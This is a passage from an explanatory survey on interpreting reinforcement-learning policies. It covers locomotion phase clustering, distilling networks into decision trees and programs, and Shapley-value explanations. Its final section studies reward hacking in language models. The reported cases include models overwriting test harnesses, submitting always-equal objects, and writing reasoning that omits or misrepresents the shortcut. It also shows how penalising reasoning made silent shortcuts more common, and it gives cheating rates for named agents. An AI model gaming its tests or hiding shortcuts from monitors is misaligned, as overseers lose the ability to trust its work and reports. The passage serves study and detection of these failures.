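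Reading such a map takes time and experience. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automated the process by taking the order of events into account. Its algorithm assigns a state to a cluster only if the moments just before and after it also fit there, and it favours sets of clusters in which each one leads predictably to the next.

### The phases of a run

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) rely on a similar preference for predictable transitions in their study of running, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*. Running consists of phases, such as landing and pushing off, that repeat in a regular order. The researchers looked for these phases in HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated robot with a front and a back leg. Its policy is a small network trained with TD3, a model-free actor-critic method for continuous actions. At each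 step the network receives 17 numbers, including the robot's height, joint angles and speeds, and sets the torque (turning force) at six joints.

Yasui and colleagues recorded five runs of 1,000 steps. They placed the robot's states on a flat map using UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and merged neighbouring states into groups. They tried every number of groups from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest transition entropy:

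H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of states in group i, and p(j|i) is the probability that the next state belongs to group j. A group adds nothing to H if it always leads to the same next group, and 0.69 times its share of the states if it leads to either of two groups with equal probability.

The lowest value came from ten groups, which the researchers interpret as phases. To find out what the policy responds to in each phase, they fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that predicts each torque as a sum of separate curves, one per input:

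torque = f₁(height) + f₂(body angle) + … + b

The term b is a constant. The inputs whose curves contribute most are the ones the policy seems to rely on in that phase.

| Phase | What the robot is doing | Most influential inputs | Joints mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air, legs spread | Height, vertical speed, thigh angles | Several |
| 1 | Landing on the front leg | Height, front thigh angle | Front foot |
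| 2 | Pulling in the back leg | Rotation speed of the body, back thigh speed | Front foot |
| 3 | Still pulling in the back leg | Back thigh speed, height | Front leg |
| 4 | Leaning back | Rotation speed of the body | Front shin |
| 5 | In the air again | Body angle, front thigh angle | Back shin, front foot |
| 6–7 | Leaning further back, then landing on the back leg or both | Height | Front shin |
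| 8 | Pushing off again | Back thigh movement | Back foot |
| 9 | Rising into the air | Height | Front foot |

Each phase except 5 had one next phase that the robot moved to more than 70% of the time. From phase 5, the robot returned to phase 0 in 276 cases, completing a short cycle, and went on to phase 6 in 244. Phases 6 to 9 look like a recovery, with an extra landing and jump before the robot rejoins the normal cycle.

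### Is the branch a decision?

Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the two outcomes of phase 5 and found that the body's rotation speed influenced the torques much more strongly in the cases that led to phase 6. They conclude that the policy switches between the two cycles according to this speed. Dividing the run into phases helped here, because an average over the whole run would have diluted the effect.

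Still, they sorted the cases by what happened afterwards, so the result is a correlation. They also grouped the states of the robot's body, whereas Zahavy and colleagues grouped the network's activations. The phases therefore describe a motion that the policy and physics produce together, and don't show that the network represents phases. A robot that rotates too fast may end up in phase 6 whatever the policy does. The researchers could test this by changing the rotation speed in phase 5, once with the policy responding normally and once with the torques held at their usual values.

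The rules are also approximate, accounting for 61% to 90% of the variation in the torques, depending on the phase, with the worst fit when the front leg lands. A sum of separate curves can't capture how the effect of one input depends on another, such as a response to rotation that matters only near the ground. Yasui and colleagues argue that the rules need only capture the policy's general tendencies. They report no test in which the rules control the robot in place of the network, so it is unknown whether the robot would keep running. Small errors in torque could add up and push it into positions that the rules don't cover.

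### Other bodies

The method did not produce consistent phases for Ant, a robot with four legs, or Walker2D, which has two. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) identify two causes. Similar postures can lead to different movements, so they now group moments by the current state and action together with the next state and action. Transition entropy also favours groups that are too broad, because a robot that stays in one group for 100 steps is very predictable. They replaced it with a score that penalises staying put:

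C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) max Pᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i, Pᵢᵢ is the probability of staying in that phase for another step, and max Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving to the phase that most often follows. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Robot | Phases, new method | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.3 | 0.174 | 0.462 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.7 | 0.775 | 0.846 |
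| Walker2D | 12.3 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The scores improved for all three robots, but partly because the new method favours higher scores by design. It uses the same score to choose the number of phases, and it groups moments by what happens next, which makes the next phase easier to predict. The score also depends on both how regularly phases follow one another and how long they last. HalfCheetah's phases last about one step each, but a phase that lasted five steps on average and always led to the same successor would score only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Walker2D's low score may therefore reflect slow phases as well as irregular ones. The number of phases found for Walker2D varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so it is not a stable property of the policy.

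Pictures of the phases showed Walker2D dragging one leg almost like a rod while the other pulled in, kicked out and landed, which a score would not show. The researchers have not yet fitted rules to the phases of the new robots.

### Habits outside familiar conditions

Clustering can be applied to tasks where nobody knows which concepts matter, if the behaviour repeats often enough to form groups. Yasui and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for tasks without a regular rhythm. In all these studies, the recordings come from conditions close to those in training. HalfCheetah's rules describe states that occur when it runs normally, so they give no basis for predicting what it would do with an injured leg. ForageWorld's arenas are new to the agent, but they all have the same size and orientation, which the researchers think is why one decoder works across them. Agents that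 played Atari games well often failed when researchers altered the games slightly, and recordings of ordinary play would not have revealed this.

Biologists deal with this problem by experimenting on animals as well as watching them. One of the ant tracks that Simmons-Edler and colleagues use for comparison comes from an experiment in which the ant searched for its nest after being displaced. Researchers could run a similar test in ForageWorld by moving a sleeping agent 20 squares to the east. If the agent navigates by tracking its own movements, it should miss its next food patch by 20 squares to the east. If it relies on landmarks, it should correct its course once it recognises its surroundings.

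## Policies rewritten as decision trees and programs

Yasui and colleagues fitted readable rules to a running robot but did not test whether those rules could control it. Other researchers want a readable policy that can play the game on its own. This is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the ball above the paddle?" that ends in an action, but it can also be a linear formula or a short program. Researchers either distil a trained network into the readable form or train the readable form directly with reinforcement learning, which avoids errors from copying the network but is harder.

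### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest form of distillation is *behavioural cloning*. Researchers record the network as it plays and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. The recording contains only states that the network reaches, so when the tree makes a mistake, it may enter a state that the network would have avoided. It has no examples to follow there and is likely to make another mistake. If a tree errs in 1% of familiar states and at every step after its first error, it will make about 37 errors in 100 steps on average, compared with one if it recovered every time.

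An algorithm called DAgger, published in 2011, corrects this by collecting examples from the states that the copy reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to create VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each state and the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action that the network would have taken there.
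4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new tree to a weighted sample of them all, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weights are VIPER's own contribution. DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad, but VIPER draws each state in proportion to how much the worst action would cost there:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

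In cart-pole, for example, suppose the network predicts that the pole will stay up for another 150 steps. If the pole is upright, a wrong push might reduce this to 149, which gives a weight of 1. If the pole is about to fall, a wrong push might reduce it to 10, which gives a weight of 140. The dangerous state therefore appears 140 times as often in the tree's training data, and more of the tree's tests are used to choose the right push there.

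This makes the trees much smaller. In Pong, Bastani and colleagues distilled a DQN that won every game 21–0. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Because VIPER weights mistakes by how much reward they lose, it also favours trees that play well over trees that resemble the network. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a row of states in which the expert walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the largest reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. A copy that always goes left makes only one mistake, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. The second copy scores higher on VIPER's measure because it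 is the better policy, though it explains the expert poorly. This suited the researchers, who wanted policies whose safety they could prove.

VIPER needs to query the expert network throughout training. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes a method for cases where only old recordings of the expert and value estimates are available. It fits a linear policy to the expert's action probabilities, giving extra weight to actions with a high advantage. In financial trading, for instance, buying or waiting often makes little difference, so the copy should match the expert most closely at the few moments when prices move sharply. But the recordings contain only states the expert visited, so the method can't teach the copy to recover from its own mistakes.

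### What the copy leaves out and what it adds

The Pong tree may use different cues from the network it imitates. Its inputs describe the ball and the agent's own paddle, but not the opponent's paddle, which many DQN agents rely on. Because the opponent's paddle stays almost level with the ball, the tree can reproduce the moves of a network that relies on that paddle without having its position as an input. Nobody tested whether this DQN relied on the opponent's paddle. If it did, anyone reading the tree to understand the network would have missed that flaw.

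A copy can also have flaws of its own. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified version of Pong, with three walls and a paddle at the bottom. The resulting 31-node tree made no mistakes in 50 test games. They then used a solver, a program that checks whether any state can satisfy a set of conditions, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although it may have failed from others.

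The researchers found the faulty part of the tree and added a test at the top to override it. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses, given the game's simplified physics and a minimum ball speed. This is a stronger guarantee than any number of test games, but it applies only to the tree, so anyone who wants it has to use the tree instead of the network.

### Training a tree directly

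Training a tree directly as the policy avoids the risk of misrepresenting an original policy, because there isn't one. But PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments, and each test in a tree either passes or fails. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decisions, so it provides no information about which way to move it.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, get around this with a method called SYMPOL. Each test in the tree has a yes-or-no result when the agent acts, but the training algorithm calculates updates as if the result changed gradually around the threshold. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since it doesn't choose the actions. Changing the test at the top of the tree can redirect every state, so SYMPOL also collects more experience before each update as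 training goes on.

After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees averaged about 50 nodes. The table compares their scores on five control tasks with those of a neural network and of trees distilled from one. The distilled trees were up to eight tests deep and averaged 292 nodes across all the tasks in the study. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
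|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

The directly trained trees match the network on three tasks and come closer to it than the distilled trees do on Pendulum. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, both kinds of tree score far below the 200 points usually needed to solve the task. A safe landing depends on combinations of quantities, such as speed relative to height, and a tree that tests one quantity at a time can only approximate these in steps. Trees do better in grid worlds, where the relevant facts are often yes or no. In one grid with a wall of lava, the SYMPOL tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

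### A tree without a goal

In DistShift, another grid world, the agent has to walk around lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava doesn't move. SYMPOL consistently solved the task with a small tree in which each test checks whether a certain object is at a certain position near the agent.

Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that it mainly kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and that it stopped the agent from stepping into lava. It had learned a route that happened to end at the goal. They predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava to random positions. Neural networks trained on the original layout failed too. A new tree trained on random layouts learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, and it solved the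 altered levels.

The agent got stuck, much as the Pong agents lost the ability to play, though the researchers describe this as goal misgeneralisation. DistShift was also designed to expose this kind of failure, so they already had reason to suspect one. Still, reading a tree allows a firmer conclusion than analysing a network, because a tree contains only its tests. If none of them leads the agent towards the goal, the agent isn't looking for it. The analysis of the CoinRun network, by contrast, missed some of the ways the agent detected buzzsaws.

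### Measuring readability without people

This kind of reading becomes impractical as trees grow. VIPER's tree for the simulated robot HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, report that Metis, a distillation method for agents that manage communication networks, produces trees with 3,200 to 5,000 nodes and takes about 30 minutes to retrain. Their rival method summarises the agent's behaviour in a separate graph for each network measurement, with at most 45 nodes per graph. Those graphs are easier to read, but a graph for one measurement can't show a rule that depends on two together.

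The difficulty of following a single decision depends on the number of tests leading to it, not on the total number of nodes in the tree. A balanced tree with 5,000 nodes reaches an action after 11 or 12 tests, which a patient person could work through, but reading the whole tree would be much harder. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton uses the term *simulatability* for a person's ability to work out a model's answer by hand, and he distinguishes the effort of calculating one answer from the effort of reading the entire model. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can list the rules behind any action in VIPER's trees, but the deep trees are too large for them to do the computation themselves.

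Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use a computer to estimate both kinds of effort. They measure the time a policy takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of calculating one answer, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. To compare policies fairly, they first "unfold" each one into a plain Python program without loops or whole-array operations, so that a network doesn't appear simple just because efficient software hides its calculations.

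One of these programs plays Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car rolling right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes left. A reader can do these sums in a minute or two but may need to work through several examples to notice that the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This is obvious in SYMPOL's tree for a similar version of the task, because the tree's main test is whether the velocity is negative.

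### Readability and performance

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies from existing networks, using versions of behavioural cloning, DAgger and VIPER's weighted method. The policies covered 16 tasks, from cart-pole to Atari games, and came in 15 types: linear policies, two kinds of tree in five sizes each, and small neural networks in four sizes. DAgger produced better policies than behavioural cloning in both groups of tasks where the researchers compared the two.

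The researchers found that readability doesn't always reduce performance. In Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and only the simpler policies solved Pong. A small network gave the best balance of simplicity and reward in Lunar Lander, while a tree did so in Pong. No type of policy solved Seaquest, where the list of objects on the screen contains 180 numbers. When the researchers tried to predict how simple a good policy could be, the number of inputs was the most important factor for both measures of simplicity.

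These results are for policies trained to copy an expert, so they don't rule out a simple policy that solves Seaquest. A better training method might find one that distillation missed. The comparison with networks also covers only very small ones. The better performance of simpler policies in Pong may therefore reflect how well each type imitates the expert more than what the game requires.

The two measures sometimes rank trees and networks differently, because trees choose actions faster but a small network can take up fewer bytes than a tree. Lipton had already argued that a compact network might be easier to read than a very deep tree. Neither measure reflects what the inputs mean, since a computer runs a test just as quickly whether its input is labelled "height" or "feature 13".

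### Studies with people

Kohler and colleagues support their computer measures by comparing them with user studies from 2010 and 2011, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations, including neural networks. Work from 1999 had found that people also judge models of the same kind differently depending on their size. The measures fit both findings once the policies are unfolded. However, the older research concerned classifiers, which make one decision at a time, for example about a protein's function. A policy makes a series of decisions that affect one another, so someone who can work out each decision correctly may still not foresee where they lead.

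*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested people's understanding of a policy by asking 50 participants to work out which action a decision tree would take in four situations from Ms. Pac-Man. The participants then rated their trust in the tree. The study included no networks or linear policies, so it can't show that trees are easier to follow. The participants seem to have worked with a different tree from the one shown in the paper. The paper's tree first tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands.

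Asking people to follow a tree from test to test measures whether they can apply its rules. A more demanding study would have them read a policy and then predict what it will do in an unfamiliar level, as Marton and colleagues did with DistShift.

### Readable rules about unnamed features

Trees work best on tables in which each column has a clear meaning, and they struggle with images (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*). ReShap deals with this by compressing the screen into 16 numbers with a neural network. It records 1,000 games, then fits a tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression with one weighted sum per action to the network's choices. It also scores how much each number contributed to each choice. Despite the method's name, these scores are used only to interpret the policies, not to fit them.

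In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees scored almost exactly the same as the PPO and DQN agents they copied. But under a typical rule, the agent takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Nobody knows what these features represent, so how the policy interprets the screen is as unclear as before. The paper also shows the trees only to a depth of three tests, although the researchers measured the performance of the full trees.

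The copies were less reliable on Lunar Lander, whose inputs have physical meanings. The table shows their scores as a percentage of the original agent's score.

| Original agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

A2C is another actor-critic method. Linear regression fails partly because it treats the action numbers as quantities, as if action 2 lay halfway between 1 and 3. Small errors then build up until the lander crashes. ReShap collects examples only from the original agent's games, so it has the weakness that DAgger and VIPER were designed to correct.

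The DQN results also show that closer agreement with the network does not guarantee a higher score. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, compared with 73% for logistic regression, but scored less than a quarter as much. Qian and colleagues therefore use score as their main measure. That makes sense for choosing a policy to use, but a copy that scores twice as much as the original does not faithfully represent how the original plays.

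### What Shapley values explain

ReShap's contribution scores are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. They divide a result among the players who produced it by how much each player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In a parliament of 100 where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2, any two parties can pass a law together, so each has a Shapley value of one third. To explain a policy, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the probability of an action as the result.

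In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) point out that the calculation depends on what the agent would do if some inputs were missing. They imagine two self-driving vehicles that turn right at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction and distance to their destination. The table gives each vehicle's probability of turning right.

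| Visible part of the sign | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For vehicle A, seeing the direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether or not the distance is visible, so the direction gets a value of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For vehicle B, whichever of the two is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a value of 0.25. The explanations differ even though the vehicles behave identically when the whole sign is visible.

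A policy needs all its inputs, so researchers have to decide how to fill in the missing ones. Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy's choices over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs. This avoids impossible situations, but it can give credit to an input the policy ignores if that input is correlated with one it uses. In Pong, the method would divide the credit almost equally between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, even if the network used only the paddle's height. Filling in the missing inputs independently of the known ones would give the ball no credit in that case, but it would also test the network on screens the game never produces.

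### Why a rule pays

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish an agent's *behaviour*, its *outcomes* and *predictions* of those outcomes. The same input can matter for one of these and be irrelevant to the others. In their example, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns at the first junction, but it does not affect the distance travelled because the left and right routes are equally long. The mileage on the sign does not influence a vehicle that only follows directions, but it helps an observer predict how far the vehicle still has to go.

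A readable policy shows what an agent does, but not why that behaviour works. In Mountain Car, the rule is to push in the direction of travel, which often means driving away from the goal. This works because the engine is too weak to climb the hill from a standstill, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Neither the tree nor the formula contains this explanation. A reader who doesn't know it could predict every push without being able to tell whether the rule would work with a stronger engine or a steeper hill.

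## Language models that learn shortcuts from rewards

People can read a small decision tree because it contains only its tests. A language model has too many weights to read, but it can write out its reasoning in plain words before it answers, and that text looks like an explanation of the policy. Such an explanation would be most useful when a model has learned *reward hacking*, which means earning its reward by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. As with the Crafter agent that walked into lava, the problem is in the reward, in this case because the model also earns it for answers that nobody wanted.

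### How a score changes the text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probabilities the network gives to each possible token. Before reinforcement learning, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. During reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts and receives a score for each. For mathematics or code, a program can score the answer by checking the result or running tests. For open-ended requests, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

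A policy-gradient method then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. PPO does this with a critic, which estimates the score to expect from the text so far. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average of their rewards serves as the usual result:

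Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four programs for one problem, and each earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If only the first passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the first program's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73.

| Rewards of the four programs | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
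|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If all four programs pass or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A success on a hard problem counts three times as much here as one on an easy problem. The calculation is the same if a program passed by cheating.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that gives every token of a response the same advantage. When a model writes its reasoning first and then answers successfully, training makes the reasoning more likely along with the answer, even if the reasoning didn't contribute to the success. The method is model-free because it never trains the network to predict what the checker will do.

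### Shortcuts the model already knows

A game agent starts with random moves, so training can reinforce a shortcut only after the agent finds it by chance. A pretrained model may try a shortcut immediately because it has already read a great deal of code, including tests.

Wu and Tang observed this in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Many answers did this from the first training step, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. Between about step 10 and step 25, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions, few of which worked. They then returned to overwriting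 the tests, this time with lines that only printed a message, and soon did little else. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models something about what passes. A version with only print statements may also have turned up by chance and had a large advantage because almost nothing else in its group earned a reward. Their follow-up experiments point to scarce rewards as the main cause. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. The fewer correct answers Wu and Tang allowed to contribute to each update, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

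Which shortcut a model learns depends on how often it writes that kind of answer and how often the checker accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied models whose answers were scored by another language model, the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of bad answers of one kind, which the model writes in 0.1% of attempts, and 20% of another kind, which the model writes in 10% of attempts. The first kind is rewarded in 0.09% of attempts and the second in 2%, so training has far more chances to reinforce the second. In the 12 main runs where a loophole took hold, a measure combining the two frequencies correctly picked the first one to do so every time, while the judge's error rate alone picked it in six. All 12 cases arose on hard prompts, where GRPO gives each success more weight.

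Once a shortcut is common, training can spread it quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a model that already gave hacked answers 56.2% of the time. After GRPO on only 320 sampled answers, the share of answers that passed the tests had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%. The share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%, which the reward alone would not have shown.

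### Does the written reasoning reveal the shortcut?

Written reasoning is *faithful* if its steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a clear case of unfaithful reasoning. A model has to fix a faulty program and can see some of the tests. It submits a table of the expected outputs for those tests, but its reasoning describes a search for the bug.

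In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, measured how often a model's reasoning leaves out the shortcuts it was rewarded for using. They built six training environments from questions that each came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for choosing that answer. After training, the model chose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Instead, its reasoning often argued at length that the wrong answer was right.

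This shortcut is unusually easy for a model to leave out of its written reasoning, because copying a hinted answer requires no written steps, whereas an elaborate exploit may require several. Training also gave the model no reason to mention the hint, since an answer earned the same reward whether or not the model was honest about using it.

A model's reasoning does sometimes reveal a shortcut. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained several coding models with GRPO on a set of incomplete tests and kept a complete set to measure whether the programs worked. A program could exploit the incomplete tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the run early, or changing the settings of the test software. In the main experiment, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the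 complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

The paper illustrates the change with a list-sorting task. At step 20, the model sorted the list. At step 40, it submitted an object that equals everything and treated this as a correct solution. At step 80, its reasoning expressed doubt. At step 140, it stated that the object did not sort anything but would pass the tests, so anyone reading that passage would have caught the model.

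To see how much the reasoning left out, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether its program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what the tests failed to check. Two other language models scored the original reasoning and these replies from 0 to 5 for the knowledge they showed. The replies showed more knowledge than the reasoning did, even before cheating became common. The model first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and finally at identifying ways around them. Its training never required it to make these predictions about the tests.

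A good reply still doesn't prove that the model used this knowledge when it wrote the program, because it may have worked out the answer only when asked. The replies are therefore better evidence of what the model could exploit than of the rule it was following.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Grading the reasoning as well may make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning too. Shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper presents this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

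This can happen in the four-answer example. Suppose two answers fail without using a shortcut and the other two pass by using the same one. One of the passing answers mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and loses half a point for it.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.90 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.90 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1.51 |

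Training makes both shortcuts more likely, but it reinforces the silent one five times as strongly. A penalty larger than the reward would discourage the open shortcut and leave the silent one as the best option. This can happen without any intent to conceal, as long as the model mentions the shortcut in some of its reasoning and not in the rest, because the penalty then favors the reasoning that leaves it out. An evaluator that reads only the text can't correct this because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, reward models have no direct access to the model's internal computations.

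According to a passage from the model's safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only about a tenth, far less than the 61% drop in terminology suggests.

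The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from a single small run that was not part of any production model. Counting terms can also miss shortcuts that the model describes in other words.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

If the text is unreliable, the network's activations may be more informative. Wu and Tang searched the activations for three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and being aware of an evaluation. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, with the two sentences in each pair differing only in the concept. They computed a direction for the concept as Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector for the maze-solving mouse, but averaged over 60 pairs instead of using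 one. An answer scores high on a concept when its activations point in that concept's direction.

The shortcut score rose as the models learned to overwrite their tests, and it stayed level in models that couldn't overwrite them. When one answer cheated and another didn't, the cheating answer had the higher shortcut score 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style ranked the cheating answer higher 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions for deception and awareness of evaluation tracked the cheating less closely than the shortcut score did. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent this behaviour mainly as opportunistic corner-cutting rather than as a deliberate attempt to fool an evaluator.

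The scores don't fully support that conclusion. A network that has just rewritten a test may represent the rewrite as a shortcut, as a reader would, without that representation having caused the rewrite. The paper's description of the method adds to the uncertainty. For the training experiment below, it places the measurement at the last token of the prompt, but all answers to a problem share the same prompt, so their scores could differ only if the researchers measured at a later point.

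In that experiment, Wu and Tang subtracted a penalty from the reward of any answer whose shortcut score was above its group's average:

r′ = r − 2 × max(z, 0)

The number z is how many standard deviations the answer's score lies above the average. If one program in four overwrites the tests and the other three have equal, lower scores, the cheating program's z is 1.73. Its reward then falls from 3.5 to 0.04, less than the 0.5 that an honest program earns for compiling. Lowering the reward this way suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model was writing. However, it can't favour an honest answer if all four programs overwrite the tests.

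Beigi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such directions affect behaviour. They derived three directions from a model's activations while it assessed fixed programs, so the directions could not simply reflect what the model had just written. They then removed all three while the model wrote new programs, using the same kind of subtraction that blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. The model cheated less, and its coding ability stayed largely intact when there was no evaluator to fool. The knowledge represented along these directions therefore contributes to the cheating, although, as with the buzzsaws, the network may have other ways of doing the same thing.

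Researchers can easily find features that correlate with reward but have little to do with how the model earned it. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward reasoning from a model trained with GRPO. Its features separated the two kinds well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an autoencoder trained without regard to reward scored 0.01. But the features mostly reflected whether the solution was complete.

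### How often current models cheat

The company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. The table lists some of these models and the share of runs in which each one cheated.

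| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom models are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between neighbouring models could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

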